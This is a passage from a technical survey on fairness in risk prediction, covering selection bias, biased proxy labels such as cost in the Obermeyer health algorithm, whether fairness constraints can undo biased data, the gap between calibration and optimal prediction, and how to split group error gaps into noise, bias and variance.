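A group-aware model fitted to these data scores people in group 1 at 0.29 and people in group 2 at 0.17. If the developers test the model on other people from the same source, it looks perfectly calibrated and satisfies sufficiency. But a clinic that treated everyone with a score above 0.25 would treat all of group 1 and none of group 2, even though everyone has the same risk.

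Leaving out group membership would help here. A group-blind model would give everyone 0.24, which is still far too low but treats the two groups alike. People usually argue for the group-aware optimum on the grounds that it gives each group its true risk, but this argument assumes that the data reflect the true risk.

Pfohl and colleagues could see the miscalibration because they trained the model on selected data but tested it on the full population. Most developers have no such test set. If they knew $k_1/k_0$ for each group, they could divide the predicted odds by it and recover the true risk of 0.4, but they cannot work out the ratio from the selected data alone.

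### When the recorded outcome is a stand-in

Even a dataset that includes everyone can record the wrong outcome. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that many US health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex health needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

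At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the share of Black patients among those who automatically qualified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

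The algorithm did not use race as an input. Its flaw was that it predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's health. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, care in the following year cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients, so an analyst who compared scores only with costs would have found little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care cost $1,801 less a year for Black patients than for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care even with insurance, and that discrimination and distrust of the health system also reduce how much care Black patients receive.

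Cost is a proxy label, a recorded outcome that stands in for the outcome of interest. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call a proxy biased if the group-aware optimum for the proxy violates sufficiency for the true outcome. If Y′ is the proxy, this means that

$$E\big[Y \mid E[Y' \mid X, A],\, A = a\big]$$

differs between groups at some score. A clinic that uses a single cut-off on such a score in effect applies a different standard of need to each group.

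They also give a causal criterion. If the true outcome Y causes the proxy Y′, as illness causes spending, the proxy is unbiased when Y′ is independent of group membership A given Y, so that equally ill people have the same distribution of spending in every group. If the proxy causes the true outcome, as high blood pressure can cause a stroke, the proxy is unbiased when Y is independent of A given Y′.

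The causal direction between the true outcome and an unbiased proxy affects what an analyst can conclude from a test of sufficiency on the proxy. In Mhasawade and colleagues' causal graphs, the inputs affect the later variable only through the earlier one. If the true outcome causes the proxy, a model that fails the test on the proxy also fails on the true outcome, but passing does not guarantee the same, because a noisy proxy can hide a violation. If the proxy causes the true outcome, a model that passes on the proxy also passes on the true outcome, but a failure carries over only under further assumptions. If the proxy is biased, a model that passes on it must fail on the true outcome, again under further assumptions.

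Simulations with 10,000 cases were consistent with this account. A model trained on a biased proxy satisfied sufficiency for that proxy but violated it for the true outcome and for two unbiased proxies. The violation was smaller for the noisier unbiased proxy, so an analyst relying on a noisy measure could underestimate the problem.

Mhasawade and colleagues then re-examined the health cost example with synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, covering 48,784 patient-years. They trained one model to predict cost without race and another with it. Under the model without race, white patients at the 55th percentile cost more than Black patients with the same score. Adding race removed this difference in cost but widened the gap in chronic conditions. The model with race predicts lower costs for Black patients than it would from their records alone, so their scores fall although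 they are not healthier.

Both analyses rely on chronic conditions as a fair measure of need. Patients who see doctors less often may have more undiagnosed conditions, in which case the true gap in health would be larger than the data show. The synthetic data match the size and structure of the original data, so they show the mechanism well, but they are weaker evidence about the size of the effect in real patients.

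*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) trained models on data with label bias, where some of a disadvantaged group's positive outcomes were recorded as negative, and separately on data with fewer members of that group. Label bias affected fairness considerably more, mainly by reducing the group's true positive rate, and even a weak bias could have a sizable effect. This fits the theory, in which systematic mislabelling changes the group-aware optimum but removing people based on group alone does not.

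### Whether fairness constraints can undo the bias

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) proves that an equal opportunity constraint, which requires equal true positive rates across groups, can sometimes help a learner recover the model that is optimal for the real population, even if nobody knows how biased the data are. Such a constraint usually reduces accuracy when the data are sound, but when they are biased it can increase accuracy in the real population.

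Suppose an advantaged and a disadvantaged group have 1,800 members each. In each group the best rule flags 900 people, of whom 600 have the outcome. Of the 900 it does not flag, 300 have the outcome. The data are complete for the advantaged group but include only a third of the disadvantaged group's cases, chosen at random:

| Disadvantaged group | Cases, in reality | Non-cases, in reality | Cases, in the data | Non-cases, in the data |
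|---|---|---|---|---|
| People the best rule flags | 600 | 300 | 200 | 300 |
| People it does not flag | 300 | 600 | 100 | 600 |

Most of the people whom the best rule flags are now non-cases in the data. An unconstrained learner therefore flags nobody in the disadvantaged group, because doing so makes 300 mistakes in the data, compared with 400 for the best rule. In reality, flagging nobody makes 900 mistakes, compared with 600 for the best rule.

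The best rule's true positive rate is still correct in the data, since 200 of 300 is the same proportion as 600 of 900, so the rule still satisfies equal opportunity. If the learner flags nobody in the disadvantaged group, the constraint requires it to flag nobody in the advantaged group either, which adds 300 mistakes there. Across both groups, the best rule makes 1,000 mistakes in the data and flagging nobody makes 1,200, so the constrained learner picks the best rule.

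Blum and Stangl's general model also allows non-cases to go missing and some cases to appear as non-cases. Let b be the disadvantaged group's share of the population, e the error rate of the best rule, and ν the share of the remaining cases that the data record as non-cases. Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

$$(1-b)(1-2e) + b\,[(1-e)(1-2\nu)k_1 - e\,k_0] > 0,$$

$$(1-b)(1-2e) + b\,[(1-e)k_0 - e(1-2\nu)k_1] > 0.$$

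The first inequality ensures that, on the biased data, the best rule beats flagging nobody, and the second ensures that it beats flagging everybody. Both hold for any amount of this kind of bias if the disadvantaged group is at most a quarter of the population, so that most of the data are sound, and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time.

Similar-looking remedies do not work as well:

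| Remedy | Some cases missing | Some cases recorded as non-cases | Both, with non-cases possibly missing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true positive rates | Works | Works | Works |
| Equal true and false positive rates | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Reweighting cases to match the other group's base rate | Works | Works | Can fail |
| Flagging the same share of each group | Fails | Fails | Fails |

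The first row, and the success in the second, depend on inequalities like those above. Requiring equal false positive rates leads the learner to reject the best rule when labels are wrong. People whom that rule correctly flags count as false alarms, so the rule seems to violate the constraint.

Reweighting can fail because two kinds of bias can cancel out in the base rate. Suppose that 30 of 120 people in the disadvantaged group have the outcome, and that the best rule identifies them perfectly. If the data omit two thirds of the non-cases and record half of the cases as non-cases, they show 15 cases among 60 people. The base rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing. But half of the people whom the best rule flags are now recorded as non-cases, so the rule is no more accurate on these data than flagging nobody, and a learner could end up with either.

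The positive result depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must flag the same share of both groups and have the same error rate in both, with its errors spread evenly over people. The groups therefore have equal base rates, and the best rule already satisfies equal opportunity. The bias must also affect cases at random, regardless of their inputs, and the data must be unlimited. Blum and Stangl concede that equal base rates may not be realistic everywhere, but they cite evidence that some alleged crimes are about equally common across groups while arrest rates differ greatly.

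Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, relaxed some of these assumptions. They observed that a person's risk in the biased data is

$$\tilde p = \frac{(1-\nu)\,p}{p + (k_0/k_1)(1-p)},$$

where p is the true risk. This rises with p, so the bias changes the scores but not the ranking of people within a group. A different threshold for each group can therefore undo it, and an equal opportunity constraint works by choosing such thresholds.

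With this approach, Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient in the original model. The inequalities are also sufficient if the best rule's error rate varies from person to person, as long as it stays below a fixed limit under one half and the groups' base rates are equal. For arbitrary data, they considered a model that is allowed to withhold a prediction when the risk is close to one half. If the best such model satisfies equal opportunity among the people it classifies, the constrained learner classifies those people the same way.

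They also proved a result for any type of model, but it holds only when there is much less bias. The best model must stay the same under small changes to the risks, and $k_1$ must be close to $k_0$. If the tolerance is 5%, a dataset that keeps 80% of non-cases must keep between 76% and 84% of cases. The simulated datasets that kept 50% and 25% of cases fall well outside that range. If each round of data collection hides more of a group's cases, the recorded risk of everyone in the group approaches zero, and the constraint eventually can no longer correct the bias. Sharma and Deshpande acknowledge that such simple models of bias do not capture the historical and social processes behind real data.

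Even when recovery succeeds, it restores only the best yes-or-no decisions, not the true probabilities, so a clinic that later wanted to change its threshold would still have distorted scores.

*Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (2018) proves that, under certain conditions, a model adjusted to be fair on data filtered by past decisions remains unfair in the population, and to the same groups that those decisions harmed. In data from New York's stop-and-frisk policing, adjusting for fairness perpetuated the injustices the policy was known for.

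The two results are compatible because they assume different kinds of missing data. Suppose a group has 100 cases, 50 with high-risk inputs and 50 with low-risk inputs, and a model flags only the high-risk ones, so its true positive rate is 50%. If the police find 40 of the high-risk cases but only 10 of the low-risk ones, the rate in the data is 80%. Equalising the rate in the data across groups would not equalise the real rates. Blum and Stangl rule this out by assuming that cases go missing at random, but past decisions about whom to stop, test or accept usually depend on the inputs.

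### What an analyst can check

An analyst can compare the data with a trusted outside source. If the two differ in age or group membership, for example, reweighting can correct error rates for that difference. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* also shows how to use suitable benchmark data to estimate and adjust fairness measures for censored data. Comparing inputs alone cannot detect selection on the outcome, because the people missing from the data may have the same inputs as the people in it. To detect it, the analyst needs outcomes from a source without the same gaps, such as a follow-up of a random sample of people left out of the original data.

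The most useful check for label bias is a second measure of the outcome. Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem because they had diagnoses and laboratory results as well as costs. But someone has to judge whether the second measure is fair to both groups. Mhasawade and colleagues note that their method needs at least one unbiased proxy, and that it is unclear whether anyone can identify a biased proxy without one.

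Developers who plan to rely on a fairness constraint can test it on data they have deliberately biased. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) supports such tests. One of its case studies starts from data with a known best rule, discards some of a minority group's positive cases, and examines whether a constrained learner recovers the rule. Success shows that the constraint works for that type of bias, but not that the real data have it.

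When no outside data exist, an analyst can still calculate how strong the bias would have to be to change a conclusion. In the selection example, the scores of 0.29 and 0.17 correspond to odds of about 0.42 and 0.21, so the groups would have the same true risk if $k_1/k_0$ were half as large in group 2 as in group 1. People who know how the data were gathered may be able to judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

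The data alone cannot show whether a recorded risk of 17% is the true risk in a complete dataset or what remains of a 40% risk after most of the cases went missing. Forcing the model to treat the groups alike moves it away from the optimum if 17% is the true risk, but may move it closer if cases are missing. Pfohl and colleagues therefore warn that under selection bias, both disaggregated evaluation and tests of conditional independence may be invalid unless the analyst states assumptions about how the bias arose.

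## How the benchmark misleads when a model fits poorly

Even when the data are complete and correctly labelled, results about the Bayes-optimal model can mislead an analyst who applies them to a model that is far from optimal. Two bad models for groups A and B from the worked example illustrate this. Each group has 1,000 people, each with a risk of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8, and the optimal model errs on 26% of group A and 17% of group B.

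### Two bad models that look acceptable

Suppose a hospital installs a model that ignores its inputs and flags everyone by giving them a score of 1. It is wrong about every person without the outcome, which is 50% of group A and 77% of group B. Its excess error is 24 points in group A and 60 points in group B. The gap in error rates between the groups also reverses, since the optimal model makes more mistakes in group A.

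An analyst who compares true and false positive rates will find no difference, because all four are 100%. Controlling for the inputs X reveals nothing either. The model is wrong about 90% of people with a risk of 0.1, 60% of those at 0.4 and 20% of those at 0.8, whatever their group. Reweighting the whole population to match group B's inputs therefore gives

$$0.7 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 77\%,$$

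which is group B's own error rate. T, the difference between the two, is zero, so the inputs seem to explain the entire 27-point gap.

People with the same inputs have the same score and the same risk. If the model were optimal, no better-fitting model could remove the gap without doing worse for someone. But this model fits so poorly that almost any sensible model would be better for both groups. Pfohl and colleagues point out that under covariate shift, an arbitrarily poor group-blind model passes the control for X just as the optimum does. The control therefore cannot distinguish a gap caused by too little data or the wrong type of model from a gap that follows from the data.

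Suppose another model is optimal for group A but gives everyone in group B a score of 0.23, the group's base rate. This could happen if the developers had so few records from group B that the model learned only the average. With a threshold of one half, this model flags nobody in group B and misses all 230 people with the outcome, whereas the optimal model finds 80 of them. The error rate in group B rises from 17% to 23%. The gap in error rates between the groups shrinks from 9 percentage points to 3, so an auditor who looked only for small gaps would prefer this model, even though it is worse for group B and no better for group A.

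The flat scores are calibrated, as group averages always are. Controlling for the score R also gives a T of zero, but only because nobody in group A scores 0.23, so the method compares group B with itself. Pfohl and colleagues warn that a poorly fitted model with severe fairness problems can pass this check, as it can any test of sufficiency.

| Model | Error in A | Error in B | T for B, controlling for X | T for B, controlling for R |
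|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 26% | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| Flags everyone | 50% | 77% | 0 | 13.5 points |
| Scores everyone in B at 0.23 | 26% | 23% | 4.8 points | 0 |

In this example, each model passes one control and fails the other. When everyone scores 1, the outcome occurs for 50% of group A and 23% of group B at the same score, and controlling for R reveals this difference. With the flat scores, the hospital flags people at a risk of 0.8 in group A but not in group B, and controlling for X reveals that difference. An analyst should therefore run both controls, but some harmful models pass both.

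### Redlining and other calibrated harms

One such case is the bank that estimates default risk from ZIP codes alone, which Corbett-Davies and colleagues compare to the illegal practice of redlining. Suppose it lends to applicants whose default risk is below 20%. In the south of a city, half the applicants have a good credit history and a 5% risk, and the other half have a 45% risk. In the north, the two halves have risks of 5% and 15%. These figures are the same for Black and white applicants, but 800 of 1,000 Black applicants live in the south, compared with 200 of 1,000 white applicants.

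| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved |
|---|---|---|
| Using ZIP code only | 200 | 800 |
| Using ZIP code and credit history | 600 | 900 |

If the model uses only ZIP codes, everyone in the south scores 25% and the bank refuses them all, including 400 Black applicants and 100 white applicants whose risk is only 5%. Yet T is zero under both controls, because applicants with the same ZIP code and credit history have the same score and the same risk, and applicants with the same score default equally often in both groups.

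Ignoring information can also favour a group. In an example from *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017), a decision-maker wants to release all white defendants and detains anyone whose risk of reoffending is 30% or more. In both groups, 20% of defendants reoffend. The algorithm uses prior arrests and other information to give Black defendants risk scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but it gives every white defendant the average score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but only Black defendants go to jail.

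Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe how a designer can move a group's scores towards its mean by giving some high-risk and low-risk members their average score. This harms the group if its mean is on the unfavourable side of the threshold and benefits it if the mean is on the favourable side. Adding random noise to a group's data before fitting the model has a similar effect. The 2017 paper points out that the resulting scores look like a plausible distribution of risk, so nobody can tell from scores and outcomes alone whether the inputs were already noisy or someone added the noise on purpose. It found no evidence that any organisation had done this deliberately, but carelessness can produce the same scores.

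All these cases exploit the difference between a calibrated score and a true probability. *Beyond calibration* (2022) calls it a common confusion to treat the two as the same. People with the same calibrated score may have very different risks. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) measures this hidden variation with the grouping loss. For squared loss, the squared difference between score and outcome, it is

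$$E\big[\mathrm{Var}(f^*(X) \mid R)\big],$$

the average variance of the true probabilities among people with the same score. For the flat scores in group B it is 0.05. A calibration check detects none of it.

Poor scores can even lead to the best possible decisions at one threshold. *Beyond calibration* gives an example of a calibrated model with optimal accuracy even though all its scores are wrong. Something similar would happen in group B if a model gave a score of 0.17 to all 900 people at the two lower risk levels and 0.8 to the rest. The model would have no excess error at a threshold of one half. But if the hospital lowered the threshold to 0.3, the model would wrongly leave out the 200 people with a risk of 0.4.

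### What carries over to a nearly optimal model

No real model is exactly optimal, so results about the optimum would be of little use if they failed as soon as a model fell slightly short. Liu and colleagues proved that some of them hold approximately. They compare a model f with the group-aware optimum, even if f doesn't receive group membership. They measure its departures from calibration and sufficiency by

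$$\text{cal} = E\,\big|R - E[Y \mid R, A]\big|, \qquad \text{suf} = E\,\big|E[Y \mid R] - E[Y \mid R, A]\big|.$$

The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the outcome rate among people in the same group with that score. The sufficiency gap is the average distance between that group's outcome rate and the rate for everyone with the score. If L(f) is the model's average loss and L* that of the group-aware optimum, then

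$$\max\{\text{cal}, \text{suf}\} \le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}}.$$

The proof assumes that the loss is at least κ times the squared distance between score and outcome, where the constant κ depends on the loss and equals 1 for squared loss. The loss must also be a Bregman divergence, a type of loss for which the true probability is the best prediction, and its average slope must be zero at the optimum. Squared loss and logistic loss, both common in training, meet these conditions.

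An evaluator can't conclude from a low excess error rate that a model is nearly calibrated. In the worked example, a model that gave a score of 1 to everyone with a risk of 0.8 and a score of 0 to everyone else would make no more wrong decisions than the Bayes-optimal model, but its scores would be badly miscalibrated.

Under squared loss, the excess loss L(f) − L* is the average squared distance between the model's scores and the true probabilities. Averaging over people in a group with the same score cancels errors in opposite directions, so the calibration gap cannot exceed the typical size of the errors, which is the square root of the excess loss. The outcome rate for everyone with that score is also within this distance of the score on average, so the sufficiency gap is at most twice the square root of the excess loss.

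Because the guarantee limits the calibration gap only to the square root of the excess loss, even a small excess squared loss of 0.01 allows a gap of 10 percentage points. Liu and colleagues show that no general bound can do better than a square root. In their worst case, the inputs are points on a circle, the risk rises steadily in one direction, and the two groups are on opposite sides of a line through the centre. With n training examples, ordinary least squares has an excess loss of order 1/n, but no method for learning a linear score can reliably keep the calibration and sufficiency gaps below order 1/√n.

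The bound also works in only one direction, since the flat scores in group B are calibrated but far from optimal.

To show when the excess loss will be small, Liu and colleagues split it into three parts for squared loss:

$$L(f) - L^* = \underbrace{L(f) - \inf_{g \in F} L(g)}_{\text{too little data}} + \underbrace{\inf_{g \in F} L(g) - L(f^U)}_{\text{model too simple}} + \underbrace{E\big[\mathrm{Var}_A(f_A^* \mid X)\big]}_{\text{group not visible}}$$

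Here F is the set of models the developers could have fitted, $f^U$ is the group-blind optimum and $f_A^*$ is the group-aware optimum. More data reduces the first part and a more flexible model reduces the second, but neither affects the third, which is zero whenever the two optima are the same. In the earlier example with groups of equal size and risks of 0.6 and 0.3, the group-blind optimum misses each group's true risk by 0.15, so the third part is 0.15², or 0.0225.

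### The lower bound on separation

Liu and colleagues also worked out how far a nearly optimal model must depart from separation. They define the separation gap as

$$\text{sep} = E\,\big|E[R \mid Y, A] - E[R \mid Y]\big|,$$

which compares the average score of people with a given outcome in one group with the average for everyone with that outcome. They prove that

$$\text{sep} \ge \frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X, A)\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \cdot E\,\big|q_A - \bar q\,\big| - 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{\kappa}},$$

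where $q_A$ is a group's base rate and $\bar q$ is the overall rate. The fraction is the share of the variation in outcomes that remains unpredictable even with the inputs and the group. The bound has no force if perfect prediction is possible or the base rates are equal, the same two exceptions as in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem.

In the worked example, the unpredictable share is 66% and the base rates differ from the overall rate by 0.135, so the optimum's separation gap must be at least 0.66 × 0.135, or 0.089, which is also its actual gap. For other models, the lower bound falls quickly as excess squared loss grows. It is 0.044 at an excess loss of 0.0005 and reaches zero at 0.002, which corresponds to scores that are typically wrong by about 4.5 percentage points. Even a model as bad as the one that flags everyone can satisfy separation perfectly.

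Liu and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the difference between the groups' average scores.

### Evidence from two datasets

Liu and colleagues tested these predictions on two datasets. The first, Adult, has 14 features for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The second has 7 features for 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, and the task is to predict whether they reoffend within two years. For each dataset, the researchers trained a logistic regression on 80% of the data and tested it on the rest.

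On the Adult data, the scores were approximately calibrated by race and by gender. Leaving out the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the confidence intervals for the groups still overlapped in each tenth of the score range. The intervals also overlapped in most or all score ranges for groups based on age, education, type of employer and working hours, and for combinations of race and gender. This is what the theory predicts when the other inputs largely reveal the group or make it irrelevant. But overlapping intervals are weak evidence of calibration for small groups, because their intervals are wide.

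The researchers could not calculate the excess loss because they did not know the true probabilities, so they changed things that should affect it. More training examples reduced both the loss and the sufficiency gap, which approached zero for race, but did not shrink the separation gap. Making the model less flexible, by removing features or restricting its weights, increased both the loss and the sufficiency gap.

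The Broward results were noisier. The sufficiency gap by race fell as training data increased, while the separation gap levelled off at about 0.05. The sufficiency gap by gender stayed at about 0.03 throughout. That might reflect a real limit of the model, but the estimate averages absolute differences between groups, so chance alone would keep it above zero in a small test set.

Liu and colleagues conclude that ordinary training is a simple way to achieve calibration within groups if the type of model is rich enough, there are enough examples, and the inputs approximately predict the group. They add that calibration is an adequate standard of fairness only for someone who expects an ordinary model trained on enough data to be fair.

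### A small excess can hide a large one

A low excess loss for the whole population may still conceal a badly served group. The overall excess is the average of the groups' own excesses, weighted by their sizes:

$$L(f) - L^* = \sum_a P(A = a)\,\Delta_a,$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the excess loss in group a. The group-aware optimum is the best model for every group, so none of these terms is negative. It follows that

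$$\Delta_a \le \frac{L(f) - L^*}{P(A = a)}.$$

Suppose group B made up 2% of the population, and a model was optimal for group A but flagged everyone in group B. The excess error in group B would be 60 points, but the overall excess error would be 1.2 points. Developers who checked only the overall figure might reasonably think they had nearly reached the optimum.

The same division by group size appears in Liu and colleagues' bound for a single group:

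$$\max\{\text{cal}_a, \text{suf}_a\} \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L(f) - L^*}{P(A = a)\,\kappa}}.$$

With an excess squared loss of 0.001, the average calibration gap is at most about 3 points in the whole population, but it could be as large as 32 points in a group that makes up 1% of the population. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and Liu and colleagues also construct cases in which their gaps are in fact larger. In these cases, the overall excess loss is still of order 1/n, but the worst-affected small group, with a share p of the population, has gaps of order 1/√(pn). If that group makes up 1% of the population, its gaps are about ten times the usual order of 1/√n.

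Methods designed to protect many groups at once face the same limit. *Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (2026) measures a model by its worst shortfall on any group, counting only that group's losses but averaging them over the whole population. The average shortfall among a group's own members can therefore be as large as the worst shortfall divided by the group's share of the population. If the worst shortfall is 0.5 points, a group with a 2% share could be 25 points worse off than under the best available rule. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) allows larger errors for smaller groups because a group with share p contributes only about pn of the n training examples. Both papers compare a model with the best rule in a fixed set, which may be far from Bayes-optimal.

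The small "Other" group in Pfohl and colleagues' census data may be a real example.

### Warning signs

Several simple checks can reveal a poor fit, though most of them also have an innocent explanation:

| Warning sign in a group | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The model makes more mistakes than a rule that predicts the group's more common outcome for everyone | The model does not receive group membership |
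| Scores are miscalibrated within the group | The model does not receive group membership |
| Scores cluster near the group's base rate, or the AUC is low | The inputs predict less well for this group |
| Another model with the same inputs does clearly better | Chance, if the test set is small |
| Hardly anyone in other groups has similar scores | The groups' risks really differ that much |

The model that flags everyone fails the first check in group B. It misclassifies 77% of the group, while a rule that flagged nobody would misclassify 23%, so at least 54 of the 77 points are excess error. The check detects no excess error in group A, where both rules are wrong half the time.

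The flat scores in group B also pass this check, because their error rate equals that of flagging nobody. This match is suspicious but does not prove a bad fit, since even the group-aware optimum can flag nobody when an outcome is rare, as in the flu example. The AUC is more revealing. At the optimum it is 0.79 in group A and 0.78 in group B, but the flat scores reduce it to 0.50 in group B, no better than chance. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* notes that the AUCs of true risks can differ between groups, although in practice these AUCs are often likely to be similar.

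Training a rival model is a more direct check. The same paper reports a standard regression fitted to data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County, using all the available features except race. On defendants held back for testing, its AUC for violent reoffending was 0.75, compared with 0.73 for COMPAS. The improvement is small, but it suggests COMPAS left some available information unused. It does not show which group this hurt more, and if a rival failed to improve on a model, that would not show the model is optimal.

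None of these checks would catch the redlining bank, because its model is optimal for the inputs it uses. The 2017 paper recommends inspecting the algorithm itself and not just its decisions.

### The opposite mistake

An evaluator who has learned to distrust gaps that appear explained may start to treat every gap as a sign of poor fit. In the worked example, the evaluator would then look for a fault in the model's predictions for group A, which has the higher error rate even under the Bayes-optimal model. The quickest way to narrow the gap would be to make the model worse for group B, as the flat scores do.

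When Corbett-Davies and colleagues applied a 1.5% diabetes screening threshold to risk estimates that used race, the false positive rate was 79% for Asian patients and 67% for white patients. This gap is not evidence that the model fits Asian patients badly, because the estimates were approximately calibrated for both groups and a larger share of Asian patients had risks above the threshold. Screening 75% of each group would require a threshold of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. Some Asian patients who need screening would then be denied it, and some white patients who don't need it would be screened.

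They also proved that when each group's risks vary continuously, the best single threshold gives the groups equal false positive rates only for a vanishingly small set of risk distributions. A well-fitted model will therefore almost always have some gap between those rates.

Coarse categories can also cause a false alarm. In the worked example, suppose the hospital reports the optimal scores only as "high" (above one half) or "low". Of the people labelled low, 30% in group A and 17% in group B have the outcome, so the labels violate sufficiency even though the underlying probabilities are exactly right. A designer could make each label correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups by using different cut-offs, but that would hold the groups to different standards of risk.

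Sometimes the available evidence supports either diagnosis. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) found that a widely used credit score predicted later defaults 7% to 9% less well for minority or low-income mortgage applicants. It argues that lenders have poorer information about these applicants and that better information could bring substantial gains. Lenders will need new kinds of data if the score already makes the best use of existing credit records, but otherwise a better model of those records might help. To find out which is the case, a lender would have to estimate, for each group, how well the best possible model could predict default from the existing records.

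## Estimating how far a model is from the optimum in each group

To answer the lender's question, an analyst has to split each group's error into the part that even the best possible model would make and the part it would avoid. Analysts usually start with Chen and colleagues' formula, which splits the gap in error between two groups into differences in noise, bias and variance. The remedy for a difference in noise is new variables, for a difference in bias a more flexible model, and for a difference in variance more training cases.

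The definitions use a thought experiment in which developers train the same kind of model on many datasets of the same size. For a given set of inputs, the main prediction is the one that most of these models make. Noise is the error rate of the optimal prediction. Bias is 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one and 0 otherwise. Variance is the share of models whose prediction differs from the main one.

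Take the 200 people in group B of the worked example whose risk is 0.4. The optimal model does not flag them and is wrong about 40% of them. Suppose that 30% of the trained models do flag them. Noise is then 0.4, bias is 0 and variance is 0.3, but the expected error is not 70%, because a model that flags these people is still right about 40% of them. It is 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60%, or 46%. In general, if C is the true risk and q is the share of trained models that depart from the optimal prediction,

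$$\text{expected error} = \min(C,\,1-C) + q\,|1-2C|.$$

The second term is the excess error, here 0.3 × 0.2, or 6 percentage points. Departing from the optimum adds little error where the risk is close to one half, but a lot where the outcome is nearly certain.

Chen and colleagues make the parts add up differently for error rates, by multiplying the noise by a weight, 1 − 2q. In this example, noise then contributes 16 points and variance 30. Because the weight depends on the trained models, their noise term for error rates is not simply the Bayes error. Squared loss needs no such weight. They point out that noise cancels when an analyst compares two models on the same data, so the analyst can compare the models' biases without knowing the noise. This cancellation is exact for squared loss but not for error rates.

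The order of the remedies can matter too. If 80% of the trained models flagged these 200 people, the main prediction would be wrong and the expected error would be 56%. Collecting more data might make all the models agree on the wrong prediction, which would raise the error to 60%. Developers who suspect that their type of model cannot fit a group should deal with that before collecting more data.

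### Chance in the training and test data

Variance is the easiest part to estimate. Developers can imitate new training sets by resampling the one they have with replacement, which is called bootstrapping. They then retrain the model on each resample and count how often its predictions change.

*Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* applies it to several datasets common in fairness research, usually with 101 models for each. The paper measures self-consistency, the probability that two of these models make the same prediction for a person, which ranges from about 0.5 to 1. The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on COMPAS data. About half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 18% of the models predicted differently from the majority. For nearly a quarter of the defendants, the models were split almost evenly, so the prediction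 depended on which training sample the developers happened to draw.

This instability was nearly the same for white and non-white defendants, but in the Adult income data, predictions were less stable for men than for women. High variance therefore does not always mean that variance differs between groups.

When the researchers combined the models by majority vote and declined to predict for people with low self-consistency, they found nearly equal error rates on almost every dataset. They conclude that many reported gaps come from judging one model or a handful of them. The warning about single models is sound, but the near-equality may partly reflect how they counted errors. They report that their random forests missed high earners at a rate of 11.6% for men and 5.3% for women, while Chen and colleagues found 38.8% and 44.8% with the same type of model. About 31% of the men and 11% of the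 women in the data earn more than $50,000, and multiplying Chen and colleagues' rates by these shares gives 12% and 5%. So the lower figures seem to be shares of everyone in the group, not just of the high earners. Counting this way makes errors look rare in a group with a low base rate, and here it reverses the direction of the gap.

Bootstrapping also doesn't measure bias. A model that flags everyone is perfectly self-consistent, and so is one that gives everyone in group B a score of 0.23.

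The loss a group incurs from estimation error depends on how its inputs are distributed as well as on its share of the data. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a single predictor that two groups share. Sample sizes and noise levels affect both groups through the same errors in the fitted coefficients, and the resulting losses differ only because the groups' inputs are distributed differently. Suppose a fitted line has a slope that is wrong by 0.1. The prediction is then wrong by 0.1 for someone whose input is 1 unit from the centre and by 0.3 for someone 3 units away, which is nine times the squared loss. The same coefficient error therefore causes more loss in a group with more spread-out inputs, and extra data from either group can help both. In any one training run, chance errors in the coefficients may even lower one group's loss, but only by raising the other's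 by more. This is another reason not to infer a group's estimation error from a single model.

The analyst also has to measure the gap before dividing it up, and chance in the test data makes that measurement imprecise. Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020), in *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, simulated a model with true positive rates of 95% and 90% in two groups. The smaller group made up 20% of the data, and 20% of each group had the outcome. An evaluator would need at least 96,000 labelled cases to have a 95% chance of measuring the 5-point gap to within 1 point. The COMPAS test set in their experiments had about 2,000. With 200 or fewer labels, the estimated gap often had the wrong sign.

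Their remedy also uses unlabelled cases, whose outcomes nobody has recorded. They use the labelled cases to learn how the model's scores correspond to actual risk in each group, and correct the scores accordingly. They then use the corrected scores of the unlabelled cases to estimate how often the model is right. This gave much more accurate estimates of the gaps between groups, as long as the correction was accurate.

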